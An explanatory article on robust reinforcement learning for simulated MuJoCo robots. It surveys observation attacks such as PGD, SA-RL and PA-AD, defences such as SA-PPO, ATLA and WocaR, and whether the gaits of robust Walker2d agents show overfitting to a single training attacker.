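# Do robust reinforcement learning policies learn general behaviour or overfit to one attacker?

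## How attacks on a policy work and how policies are trained to resist them

In robust reinforcement learning, agents must keep performing while something disturbs what they observe or do. An agent that scores well under attack may have learned a generally safe way to act, or only how to beat the attacker it trained with.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, a number that its designers have tied to the task. For a walking robot, the observation is a list of positions, angles and speeds, the action is a set of motor torques, and the reward is mostly for moving forward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is usually a neural network. The return is the total reward over an episode, which lasts until the robot falls or time runs out, and the natural return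 is the return with no attack. During training, most algorithms use a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

Most of the experiments use four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a single leg that has to hop forward without falling. Walker2d has two legs and moves in a vertical plane. Two robustly trained versions of it, one with a one-legged gait and one that crouches, later became a separate test case. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, and Ant has four legs and far more readings to attack.

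| Robot | Numbers in the observation | Numbers in the action | Usual attack budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.15 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 0.15 |

The attack budget, epsilon or ε, is the largest change that an attacker may make to each number in the observation at each step. Researchers apply it after rescaling the observations, so the same budget can be used for both angles and speeds. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) still used these four robots with the budgets that the papers of 2020 and 2021 had settled on. Reusing them keeps results comparable, but it has also given researchers years to tune their methods to the same four robots and four budgets.

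### What the attacker may change

An observation attack changes what the policy observes but not the true state of the environment. When a robot is in state s, the attacker replaces the reading of s with a nearby one, ŝ, and the policy chooses an action based on ŝ. The next state and the reward still depend on s and the action taken. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, illustrated the danger with a car whose GPS position is slightly off. The planned route would be safe if the reading were correct, but it leads the car into a wall.

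The same paper introduced the standard form of this setting, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, the probabilities p of moving from one state to another under each action, and a discount factor. Zhang and colleagues added, for every state s, a set B(s) of the readings that an attacker may show in place of s. In nearly all the robot experiments, B(s) is a box around s that contains every reading in which no number is off by more than ε. The threat model is the full set of disturbances available to an attacker, and the attacker is whatever picks one permitted reading for each state.

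Once the policy is frozen, the lowest return that any permitted attacker could force on it is a definite quantity, the worst-case return. Its discounted form obeys a recursive equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The policy π draws its action a from the false reading ŝ, the world moves from the true state s to s′, and the minimum corresponds to the false reading that makes the total of current and future reward as low as possible. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the equation repeatedly converges to the solution, which gives the exact worst case for a toy world with a handful of states. For a robot with 17 or 111 continuous readings, nobody can compute the minimum exactly, so experimental "worst-case" figures come from the best attacker anyone has found, and the true worst case may be lower.

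Natural and worst-case return can differ greatly. In a three-state toy environment from the same paper, the policy that is best without an attacker gets no reward once an attacker mislabels the states, because it then takes the wrong action everywhere. A random policy still collects some reward because its actions don't depend on the labels.

An observation attack can only draw out actions that the network already produces for some observation inside the box, a limit that *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) made explicit. Showing the agent ŝ in state s is equivalent to replacing its policy with one that does in s what the original would have done in ŝ. The harm therefore depends on the network as much as on ε.

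Other attacks leave the policy's observations accurate. An action attack alters the policy's commands after it issues them. An attack on the physics changes the body or the forces on it. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues proposed in 2017, a learned attacker acts directly on the simulated world, with the aim of producing a policy that copes with changes in mass, length or friction. An opponent in a shared world needs no special access. Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in 2019 that one player can disrupt the victim (the policy under attack) simply through its own movements, which the victim observes accurately. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these settings from observation attacks by considering what happens when the attacker is fixed.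 With a fixed opponent or source of pushes, the agent still sees the true state and faces an ordinary decision process, whereas a fixed observation attacker leaves it with the harder problem of acting on unreliable evidence.

The term "robust reinforcement learning" covers all of these, and *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also includes delays in the control loop and changes in a task's appearance. A claim that a policy is robust therefore means little until the reader knows the threat model. The rest of this section deals only with attacks on observations.

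### How the attack algorithms choose a false reading

Attacks on trained policies go back to *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which applied the fast gradient sign method from image classification to agents that play Atari games. The method calculates which direction of change in each pixel makes the policy's preferred action less likely, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. In many cases, a change too small to be represented in an ordinary 8-bit image cut the score by half or more.

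This was a white-box attack, which requires the weights of the victim's network. Huang and colleagues also tried black-box attacks, computing the change on a second policy trained for the same game and then showing the altered input to the victim. These attacks were weaker the less the attacker knew, but in most games they still made the victim play considerably worse.

Six algorithms account for most of the attacks on the simulated robots. The simplest is random noise, which shifts each number by a uniform random amount between −ε and +ε. It requires no knowledge of the victim and resembles a faulty sensor more than an attacker.

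Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step several times. For robots, it usually relies on a critic, a second network Q(s, a) that estimates the future return after taking action a in state s. Starting from the true reading, PGD computes how to change the reading so that the policy chooses an action with a lower Q-value in the true state. It takes a small step in that direction, moves the result back into the box if it has left it, and repeats. The attack requires the weights of both the policy and the critic.

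Zhang and colleagues (2020) identified several problems with using the critic to guide an attack. If the critic is inaccurate, the attack is weaker. The finished agent doesn't use the critic, so a test that relies on it measures the critic along with the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train most of these robots, also learns a critic V(s) for states but none for actions. Minimising V(ŝ) therefore finds a false reading ŝ that looks like a bad situation, which may not trigger a bad action. Zhang and colleagues also corrected an error in the 2018 version of the attack, which evaluated the critic at the false reading instead of the true state. The corrected attack was stronger.

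Their first replacement, MaxDiff, drops the critic. (The 2020 paper calls it maximal action difference, or MAD.) It searches the box for the reading at which the policy's action differs most from the one it would take on the true reading. Policies trained with PPO output a bell curve over actions, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the quantity to maximise is

(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)),

the squared distance between the two means, scaled by the policy's own randomness. At the true reading both this distance and its slope are zero, so plain gradient steps would never get going; the search adds random noise to them. MaxDiff requires the policy's weights and nothing else, neither rewards nor a simulator. The weakness is plain enough: the largest change of action need not be the most harmful one.

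Robust Sarsa, the second replacement, uses a critic again but trains a new one for the attack. The attacker records the frozen policy's behaviour and fits Q to the recordings, moving Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy took there. The name "Sarsa" comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. A second term in the training loss penalises the critic for estimates that jump when the action changes slightly, because such jumps produce misleading slopes. The attack then proceeds as in PGD. It requires the policy's weights and recordings with rewards, but not the critic from the original training.

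The four algorithms described so far compute each false reading separately. Sun and colleagues call such attacks myopic. A myopic attacker stops the agent from taking the best action now, while the strongest attacker may let the agent do well for a while as it heads towards a state where it will fail. Robust Sarsa does look ahead through its critic, but the critic has learned to predict what happens if the attack stops.

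SA-RL closes that gap by training the attacker with reinforcement learning. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues used the fact that a frozen policy and its world together form a new decision process, with the attacker as the agent. The attacker observes the true state s, and its network outputs a change Δ, with one number for each number in the observation. The program clips s + Δ to the box. The victim acts on the result, the world moves to its next state, and the attacker receives the negative of the victim's reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker; Zhang and colleagues used PPO. A perfect solution would be the strongest attacker in the threat model, but a trained network only approximates it, so they kept the word "optimal" in quotation marks.

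SA-RL is a black-box method. The attacker must be able to run the victim many times and see the true state and the reward, but it doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients. The drawback is a large search space. On Ant, the attacker has to choose 111 numbers at every step, while the victim chooses only eight.

PA-AD, from Sun and colleagues, exploits the difference in size between actions and observations. It splits the attacker into a "director", which learns by reinforcement learning, and an "actor", which is a fixed calculation. For a policy that picks among a few discrete actions, the director proposes a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor finds the permitted reading that pushes the policy furthest in that direction. For the robots, the director chooses a target action â, and the actor searches the permitted readings for the one that brings the policy's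 output closest to â. After the victim acts, the director receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed, as the SA-RL attacker does. On Ant, the director has to learn to choose eight numbers per step, while the SA-RL attacker has to learn to choose 111.

Sun and colleagues proved that an attacker loses little by searching over directions. At least one of the worst policies that an attacker can turn the victim into lies as far from the original as the box permits in some direction, so it is enough to find the best direction and push to the limit. The best possible director therefore produces the strongest attack, as does the best possible SA-RL attacker. Both guarantees assume perfect learning, and real training runs fall short of that by unknown amounts. PA-AD is a white-box attack because the actor computes gradients through the victim's network, but someone testing or training their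 own policy already has the weights.

Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD each train an attacker against one particular policy. The attacker's strength depends on learning rates and similar settings, so the same algorithm can produce both strong and useless attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) found that the settings that produce the strongest attackers against one kind of agent are often ineffective against another. A companion paper by the same researchers, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ran 2,328 attackers against each policy: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from Robust Sarsa. One such sweep, for one training method on one robot, took about 1,382 processor-hours.

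All six algorithms date from 2021 or earlier and are still in use. Nakanishi and colleagues ran all six in 2025, and Andam and colleagues described the three trained ones as state of the art in 2026. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library and benchmark, describes the same progression from Huang's one-step attack through PGD to attacks that exploit the sequence of decisions.

### Training a policy to resist

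The obvious defence is to attack the policy while it learns. Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir tried an early version for Atari games in 2017, as did Anay Pattanaik and colleagues for robots in 2018, by mixing false readings generated using gradients into the training data. But when Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO agents during half or all of their training steps, the agents performed worse even when they were not under attack.

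Their own method, SA-PPO, makes the network smoother. It rests on a theorem that the gap between natural and worst-case return is at most a constant times the distance between the policy's action probabilities on the true reading and on the worst permitted false one. Distance here means total variation, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. In 2026, Andam and colleagues corrected the constant to 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward possible in one step, in a version of the theorem that averages the distance over the states visited. At γ = 0.99 the constant is 20,000R. A discounted return cannot drop by more than 200R, so the bound adds no information unless the average distance is below 0.01. The theorem is a good reason to penalise the distance, but it guarantees little about worst-case return.

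SA-PPO adds a penalty, weighted by κ, to the PPO loss. For each state s visited in training, the penalty is half the largest value of (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)) over all ŝ in the box. MaxDiff maximises the same expression, so SA-PPO in effect trains a policy against MaxDiff. We would therefore expect the policy to score highly under MaxDiff whether or not it learned something general.

The maximum inside the penalty is hard to find, but it can be approximated by a search or bounded by convex relaxation. The search is the same noisy gradient search that MaxDiff uses, and it finds a bad reading that may not be the worst. Convex relaxation calculates guaranteed outer limits on a network's output over the entire box. Training against those limits covers every permitted reading at the states visited, including readings that a search would miss.

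RADIAL, which Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), uses such limits differently. It checks whether each action in the training data turned out better or worse than the policy's average. It then builds a pessimistic policy, which gives the better actions the lowest probability that any permitted reading could produce and the worse actions the highest. RADIAL trains the network to keep the usual loss low even for this pessimistic policy. The method also works with learning algorithms other than PPO.

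Neither SA-PPO nor RADIAL trains an attacker, so overfitting to one is less of a worry, though an SA-PPO policy trained with the noisy search might overfit to that search. Their weakness is that both consider disturbances only one step at a time, and some policies are fragile for reasons unrelated to how sharply the network's output changes with its input. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The short bridge is the better choice in clear weather and the wide one is better in fog, but smoothing the network will not make the agent switch bridges.

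Zhang and colleagues had made the point in 2021 with a gridworld, where an agent moves from square to square towards a goal and away from traps. The agent's policy was a lookup table rather than a neural network. An attacker that could only report a neighbouring square in place of the true one still repeatedly sent the agent into a trap. They then computed a controller with eight memory states for the same gridworld, and it almost eliminated the attack's effect. But they computed it against that one attacker, so its success doesn't show how it would do against a different one.

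Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), a method for robots, trains two networks, the policy and an SA-RL attacker. It freezes the attacker, collects a batch of experience under attack and updates the policy. Then it freezes the policy, collects another batch and updates the attacker, and it repeats these two steps until training ends. The policy can also have a memory, using a recurrent network called an LSTM, because a run of false readings may be easier to spot than a single one. The strongest version in the 2021 paper combined alternating training and the LSTM with the smoothing penalty from SA-PPO. Sun and colleagues call that combination "ATLA-PPO" when they report results, so an ATLA score seldom measures alternating training alone. Their own method, PA-ATLA, follows the same routine but replaces the SA-RL attacker with a PA-AD attacker.

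The attacker in this loop is the policy's training attacker. It changes during training, so the policy faces a succession of opponents, but each develops from the one before and all of them adapt to the same policy. A new attacker is one trained afterwards against the finished, frozen policy. A policy has overfitted to an attacker if it does well against its training attacker but badly against others that the same threat model permits. There is reason to expect this from alternating training, because the policy learns about attacks only from its training attacker, but no particular reason to expect it from smoothing.

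It also takes more training. In the comparison by Nakanishi and colleagues, ordinary PPO trained for 5 million steps on the three smaller robots and 10 million on Ant, and the ATLA methods trained for twice as many. A fixed attack budget causes another problem, which Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) illustrate with a narrow bridge in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, an attacker at full strength makes the crossing impossible and the agent learns nothing. On open ground, the same strength may hardly matter. Their method adjusts the attack in each state so that a set share of the reward at stake always stays within reach.

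Other newer methods try to account for an attack's later effects, as ATLA does, without training a second learner. WocaR, from 2022, trains an extra critic to estimate worst-case return. VALT, the 2025 method of Nakanishi and colleagues, derives the attacker from the agent's own critic and needed between half a million and 3 million steps on the four robots. Advis, from Andam and colleagues, requires no extra network or episodes. It reweights episodes already collected during ordinary training to estimate what the return would have been under attack.

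The older methods are still in use. In 2026, Andam and colleagues called smoothing penalties a standard approach, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) lists training under attack among the most widely studied defences. Chen and colleagues assembled 17 robust learning algorithms in October 2026. For agents that learn by live interaction under disturbed observations, they included only ATLA and ATLA with the smoothing penalty.

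## Two robust walking agents and what their gaits were taken to show

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compared two simulated Walker2d agents, raising the question of whether robust policies overfit to one attacker. Both agents kept a high return under attack, but they moved very differently. One was trained with PA-ATLA, which alternates between training the policy and training a PA-AD attacker, and it hopped on one leg. The other was trained with WocaR, a new method that trains no attacker, and it moved with its body lowered.

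Liang and colleagues called the hop counter-intuitive and wrote that it "may indicate some level of overfitting to a specific attacker". They found the crouch more intuitive and easier to interpret, and later cited it as an example of WocaR's "relatively more universal defensive behaviors", which in their view explain physically why the method withstands many kinds of attack. Their criticism of the hop was tentative and concerned their own earlier work, since the same four people had developed PA-AD and PA-ATLA the year before.

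### How WocaR trains a policy without an attacker

Liang and colleagues introduce WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) with the example of an agent that has to get home past some rocks and a bomb. Two routes avoid the rocks and lead home when nobody attacks, but the nearer one passes close to the bomb. As with the two bridges of Nakanishi and colleagues, smoothing the network doesn't solve the problem, because even a slight deviation beside the bomb kills the agent.

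Suppose, for illustration, that home is worth 10, the bomb −10 and γ is 0.99, and that the near route takes two steps and the wide route three. Without an attacker, the near route is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 from the start and the wide one 0.99² × 10 ≈ 9.8, so ordinary training settles on the near route. If an attacker can turn the step beside the bomb into a step onto it, the near route's worst-case value drops to −9.9, while the wide route is still worth about 9.8 as long as no deviation along it does harm.

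WocaR builds this calculation into training. It starts from the set of actions that an attacker can induce in a state s:

A(s) = {a : a = π(ŝ) for some ŝ in B(s)}

Here B(s) is again the box of permitted false readings, and π(ŝ) is the one action that the finished policy takes on reading ŝ. The worst-attack Bellman operator, T, takes any set of estimates Q(s, a) and returns a revised set:

(TQ)(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a) + γ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′)]

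The agent takes action a now, and at every later step the attacker chooses the inducible action that leads to the least total reward. This is the worst-case recursion of Zhang and colleagues, but the minimum is over inducible actions instead of false readings. The ordinary Q-learning update is similar, but takes a maximum over all actions.

Like that recursion, T converges to a single set of estimates when applied repeatedly, because each application shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. Liang and colleagues proved that the final estimate for state s and action a is the policy's worst-case return after taking a in s. The smallest of these values over A(s) is the worst-case return from s.

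Nobody can compute A(s) exactly for a neural network. WocaR uses convex relaxation to bound each motor command, then assumes that an attacker can induce any combination of commands within those bounds, including combinations that no single false reading could produce. The minimum over this larger set cannot be higher than the minimum over A(s), so the exact solution for the larger set never overstates the worst-case return.

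A network called the worst-attack critic learns these values from recorded steps. For a step from s to s′ with reward r, the training target is

y = r + γ min over â in A(s′) of Q(s′, â),

and training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. On the robots, 50 steps of gradient descent search for the minimum, which takes 18 per cent of the training time. The recorded steps come from ordinary episodes without an attack, so the method needs no extra episodes for an attacker to learn from. Liang and colleagues trained WocaR on Walker2d for 2 million steps and PA-ATLA for 5 million.

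PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the policy's average. This margin is called the advantage. WocaR adds κ times the worst-attack critic's estimate to the advantage, so an action that brings high reward but leads to a vulnerable state is reinforced less. On Walker2d, κ rises from 0 to 0.8 during training. A higher κ improves worst-case return but lowers natural return somewhat.

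WocaR also keeps the smoothing penalty from SA-PPO but multiplies it in each state by a state-importance weight:

w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

This Q is the ordinary estimate, without an attack. The weight is large where the choice of action matters a lot. In the bomb example, it is 10 − (−10) = 20 beside the bomb and close to zero on open ground. In the Atari game Pong, Liang and colleagues found a high weight for a state with the ball close to the agent's paddle. PPO has no ordinary critic for actions, so the robot version instead uses V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a), with V from PPO's own critic and Q from the worst-attack critic.

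An appendix explains geometrically why WocaR has both parts. In a world with two states, a policy's values from the two states can be plotted as a point on a plane. The permitted attacks turn that point into a region whose lowest corner is the worst case. WocaR tries to both shrink the region and raise that corner, because smoothing shrinks the region without necessarily raising the corner, while training against an attacker raises the corner without controlling the region's size.

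WocaR trains no attacker, so its policy can't overfit to one, but the policy can still come to rely on errors in the critic. The proof covers the exact solution of the recursion, whereas the critic is a network fitted to episodes without attacks and has to extrapolate to states that only an attacked robot would reach. During training on Walker2d and Ant, Liang and colleagues found that the critic's estimates followed the same trend as actual returns under PA-AD. But reward normalisation had put the two on different scales, so the comparison can't confirm that the estimates lie below the true worst case. Where the smoothing penalty relies on the noisy search, a WocaR policy could also overfit to that search, as an SA-PPO policy could.

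The code is another reason for doubt. Andam and colleagues found that the original implementation left out the state-importance weight and computed the inducible actions with a fixed budget of 0.01 on every robot, although the usual budget for Walker2d is 0.05. If the crouching agent came from that code, its critic was trained for a much weaker attacker than the one used in the tests.

### What the gait claim rests on

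The published evidence for the two gaits is a picture and some animated recordings. The picture has a strip of frames for each agent, which Liang and colleagues labelled "jumping with one leg" and "lowering down its body". The recordings accompany the paper and show full episodes on Walker2d and other tasks. Liang and colleagues don't report how many agents from each method hopped or crouched, or give measurements of the gaits, such as torso height or the share of time each foot spends on the ground.

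Liang and colleagues could have counted how many agents had each gait, since they had 30 to choose from. Because results vary so much between training runs, they reported agents with medium performance, which is a sensible guard against reporting a lucky run. But an agent with a typical return may not have a typical gait, and the paper doesn't say how they picked the two agents in the picture.

The pictures show one agent from each method, so they are fairly strong evidence of a difference between the methods if hopping is rare, and weak evidence if it is common. Suppose that the method makes no difference and that a share p of all robust Walker2d agents hop. If we draw one agent from each method at random, the chance that the PA-ATLA agent hops and the WocaR agent doesn't is p(1 − p). That is 25 per cent if half of all agents hop, 16 per cent if a fifth do, and about 2 per cent if one in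 fifty does. The evidence is weaker if the researchers chose the pair because it made a good contrast.

Even a reliable difference in gait between the methods wouldn't establish that the attacker caused it, because the two training runs also differed in the worst-attack critic and in length. Liang and colleagues could have run a more direct test, because they trained WocaR agents with 40 different values of κ on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. If the critic's influence produces the crouch, agents trained with a higher κ should hold their torsos lower. They plotted the returns of ten of these agents, but not their posture.

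### Odd gaits in ordinary training

The value of p depends partly on how often agents hop when nobody attacks them, and Walker2d's reward does not favour walking over hopping. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the current versions of these robots, describes Walker2d as Hopper with a second leg added so that it can walk forward instead of hopping. The reward increases with forward speed and includes a constant bonus for each time step without a fall and a small deduction for effort. An agent that hops and drags its second leg gets as much reward as one that walks at the same speed with the same effort.

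The best evidence that such gaits arise without an attacker comes from a different robot. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained policies that used a table of weights, with no neural network, to turn the observation directly into motor commands. Their method shifted the weights slightly in random directions, ran an episode with each shift and its opposite, and moved the weights towards the shifts that earned more reward. Training took so little compute that they could repeat it with 100 random seeds, the numbers that fix all the chance events in a training run.

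On Humanoid, a simulated human figure, different seeds led to many gaits. On the seeds where training was slow, some agents hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and others moved in a swirl. Mania and colleagues wrote that their experiment highlighted how prevalent such gaits are, but they did not report how often any of them occurred.

Mania and colleagues also found agents that didn't move at all. In the Humanoid task, an agent earns a bonus of 5 for every step it stays up, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000. Other researchers had used 2,500 as the threshold for success on this task. Mania and colleagues considered standing still a likely local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. To get past it, they removed the bonus during training.

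Walker2d was the least dependable of the six tasks. The method succeeded on only 20 per cent of the seeds, compared with about 70 per cent on the other five. Success means a high return, so these figures don't directly measure gait, but they do show that results on this robot depend a lot on chance, at least with this training method. PPO trains a neural network and adds randomness to every action, which may help an agent escape some of these traps.

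Gaits don't always vary so much. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), a simulated human body with muscles learned to sprint 98 to 101 metres in ten seconds with all five training seeds. The leg movements were symmetric and consistent across seeds, although the reward didn't include symmetry. Most of the variation was in the arms. A symmetric stride has a mechanical advantage at top speed, so the task may rule out hopping. Five seeds is also a small sample. If each seed had a 20% chance of producing an odd gait, all five gaits would still be normal about a third of the time.

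These experiments make it plausible that p is well above zero, but they can't be used to estimate it because none of them included a count of one-legged hops on Walker2d.

### Other explanations for the hop

Overfitting could produce a hop if the training attacker learned to distort the readings when the robot shifts its weight from one leg to the other, and the policy responded by no longer shifting its weight. An attacker that targeted the hop itself would then bring the robot down. But PA-ATLA's attacker also keeps learning, so it can adapt once the policy starts hopping. A hop that lasts until the end of training has therefore survived at least some attempts to exploit it. A gait can be a reason to test the policy against other attackers, but judging whether the policy has overfitted also requires its returns from those tests.

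The hop may instead be a local optimum that has little to do with the attacker. A robot that hops well has to go through a clumsy phase, in which it earns less reward, before it can walk well. An attack could make hopping harder to abandon, because a robot that is experimenting with its second leg falls more often when its readings are false. Robust training might then produce more hoppers than ordinary training without any overfitting. The PA-ATLA and WocaR agents had almost the same average natural return on Walker2d, 4,178 and 4,156, so if the pictured agents were typical, hopping lowered the return very little. RADIAL reached 5,251 on the same robot, which suggests that both could have done better.

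Chance differences between seeds could explain the gaits with even fewer assumptions. If hopping and walking earn about the same reward, the random starting weights may determine which gait an agent learns. Some PA-ATLA agents would then walk and some WocaR agents would hop, and counting the gaits of the 30 agents might have revealed this.

The robot's feet also had unequal friction, which the paper doesn't discuss. Until the latest version of Walker2d, the right foot had a friction coefficient of 0.9 and the left foot 1.9, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*. Both feet now have 1.9. Andam and colleagues note that the existing code for these robust methods relied on the old versions, so the 2022 agents very probably had one foot that slipped more easily than the other. Favouring the foot with the better grip would be a reasonable response, especially when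 the readings are unreliable. The WocaR agent presumably had the same feet and didn't hop, so friction can't fully explain the hopping, but it could have made the difference in some runs.

An uneven gait can be appropriate when the body is uneven. *Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018) describes a simulated character that carries a heavy object on its right side and moves more vigorously on its left to compensate. A penalty during training encouraged symmetric actions but allowed the resulting movement to be asymmetric. If the penalty had encouraged symmetric poses instead, the character would probably have needed a large effort on its right side to achieve them.

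Finally, the hop might in fact be stable. It looked suspicious because people find hopping on one leg precarious, but that intuition may not apply to Walker2d. Hopping is hard for people largely because they can topple sideways, and Walker2d can't, because it moves only in a vertical plane. An idle leg may even help under attack, since a wrong command to a leg that carries no weight probably does less damage than one to a leg that does.

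### The case for the crouch

Liang and colleagues' physical explanation is still a serious argument. Most attacks on a walking robot succeed by making it fall, whichever algorithm chooses the false readings. A lower body keeps the weight closer to the ground, and bent legs leave room to absorb a bad step, so a crouch should help even against attackers not seen in training. Consistent with this, they reported that the WocaR agents did well under several attack algorithms, with about 20 per cent more return than PA-ATLA under the strongest. The crouch also resembles the wide route past the bomb, because it keeps the robot away from states where one wrong action is fatal.

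No one has separated the effect of the posture from the rest of the method, which weakens the argument. When Liang and colleagues removed parts of WocaR one at a time, agents without the smoothing penalty or the state-importance weight earned less return under attack. Those agents may have crouched less, or their networks may have become more sensitive to false readings while their posture stayed the same. A direct test would be to reward a PA-ATLA agent for keeping its torso low and check whether it became harder to attack. Crouching also has a drawback in this simulator. The torso starts at a height of 1.25 and the episode ends if it drops below 0.8, so a crouching robot has less far to sink before it counts as fallen.

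Later results cast doubt on whether WocaR learns a generally safe posture. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), a WocaR agent with the Walker2d budget of 0.05 had a return of only 1,064 under PA-AD, well under half the 2022 figure. When Andam and colleagues retrained both methods on the new Walker2d, the strongest attack reduced WocaR's return to 185 and PA-ATLA's to 1,624. They didn't report gaits, so nobody knows whether their WocaR agents crouched. Either the crouch failed to protect them or WocaR doesn't reliably produce it.

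## What theory says about training against one attacker

Results as far apart as WocaR's on Walker2d are possible partly because a return under attack depends on the attacker as well as the policy. To keep the two apart, write J(π, ν) for the average return of policy π when attacker ν chooses the disturbances. The worst-case return is then

W(π) = min over ν in N of J(π, ν),

where N contains every attacker that the threat model permits, including the many that no attack algorithm has ever produced.

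Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that a single deterministic attacker can minimise a frozen policy's expected return from every state, so randomising gives the attacker no advantage. The proof assumes that the policy has no memory. An LSTM policy's next action also depends on its memory, so an attacker that observes only the robot's state may not find the worst attack.

### Why an attack can only overstate robustness

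The worst-case return W(π) is the minimum of J(π, ν) over all permitted attackers ν, so the return under any one of them is an upper bound on W(π). A weak attacker gives a high bound, which makes the policy look more robust than it is.

Testing against a weak attacker can even reverse the ranking of two policies. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary PPO policy and a smoothed SA-PPO policy on HalfCheetah with false readings chosen by a critic. The ordinary policy looked better because it kept a return of 5,761 and the smoothed one 3,589. SA-RL attackers then reduced the ordinary policy's return to −660, but the smoothed policy's only to 3,028.

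Researchers usually train many attackers and report the lowest return, which is the tightest upper bound they have on the policy's worst-case return. But they estimate each return from a limited number of episodes, and the lowest of many estimates tends to be too low. The SA-PPO policy on Walker2d averaged 2,908 over 50 episodes under SA-RL, with a standard deviation of 1,136, which gives a standard error of about 160. If a hundred attackers were equally strong, the lowest of their averages would typically fall about 2.5 standard errors, or 400, below the true value. Running the selected attacker again on new episodes removes this bias.

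### The overfitting gap

Let ν₀ be the training attacker and M a set of new attackers, trained against the finished policy. The overfitting gap is

G(π) = J(π, ν₀) − min over ν in M of J(π, ν),

the return against the training attacker minus the lowest return against the new ones. New attackers can be weak too, so the measured gap is at most J(π, ν₀) − W(π), the gap that a perfect attacker would reveal. A large gap shows that the return against the training attacker overstated the policy's robustness. A small one may only mean that the new attackers learned badly.

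Even a large gap between a policy's reward against its training attacker and its reward against a new one doesn't prove that the policy specialised. Suppose a policy earns 4,000 against its training attacker and 1,500 against the strongest new attacker. The policy may have learned a trick that works only on the training attacker. Or the training attacker may have been so weak that any policy would have earned 4,000 against it without specialising.

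Testing ν₀ on a reference policy that never trained against it helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the reference policy has a natural return of 4,500. If ν₀ cuts this to 1,200, ν₀ is a capable attacker, and the trained policy has learned to resist it without learning to resist others. If ν₀ cuts it only to 4,300, ν₀ is probably a weak attacker.

An ordinary PPO policy is a convenient reference for measuring an attacker's strength, but it is fragile. In the 2021 experiments, random noise alone cut such a policy's score on Walker2d from 4,472 to 3,007, so an attacker has to do clearly more damage than noise before its effect on an ordinary policy counts as strength. The test can also underestimate a learned attacker, which adapts to one victim and may be harmless to a policy with a different gait. A policy from the same training method with another random seed, or an earlier version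 of the same policy, is a fairer reference.

In an early attempt at training under attack, Zhang and colleagues trained Walker2d agents against false readings chosen by a critic. These agents had a return of 4,058 without attack but only 733 under the strongest of six kinds of attack, less than the 1,086 of an ordinary PPO policy. The same kind of critic attack left the ordinary policy with a return of 3,424, doing less damage than random noise. Training against such a weak attacker could hardly have prepared the agents for a strong one, whether or not they specialised, so their low return under the strongest attack is not clear evidence of overfitting.

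A weak training attacker also misleads researchers who are choosing learning rates and other settings. They normally keep the settings that give the highest return, but that return may be high because the attacker failed to learn. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that a low return is just as ambiguous, since it may come from a poor policy rather than a strong attacker. They chose their settings by the average return on robots with altered mass and friction, and kept other alterations for the final test.

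### A robot in the wind

Robust training aims to solve the max-min problem,

max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν),

which means finding the policy with the highest worst-case return. ATLA and PA-ATLA approach it by improving one policy and one attacker in turn. Vinitsky and colleagues explain with an example why this can go wrong. A robot is learning to walk east while an attacker pushes it with a wind from the north or the south. If the attacker always blows from the same side, the robot can learn to lean against it. Once the wind stops, the robot still leans and may become unstable.

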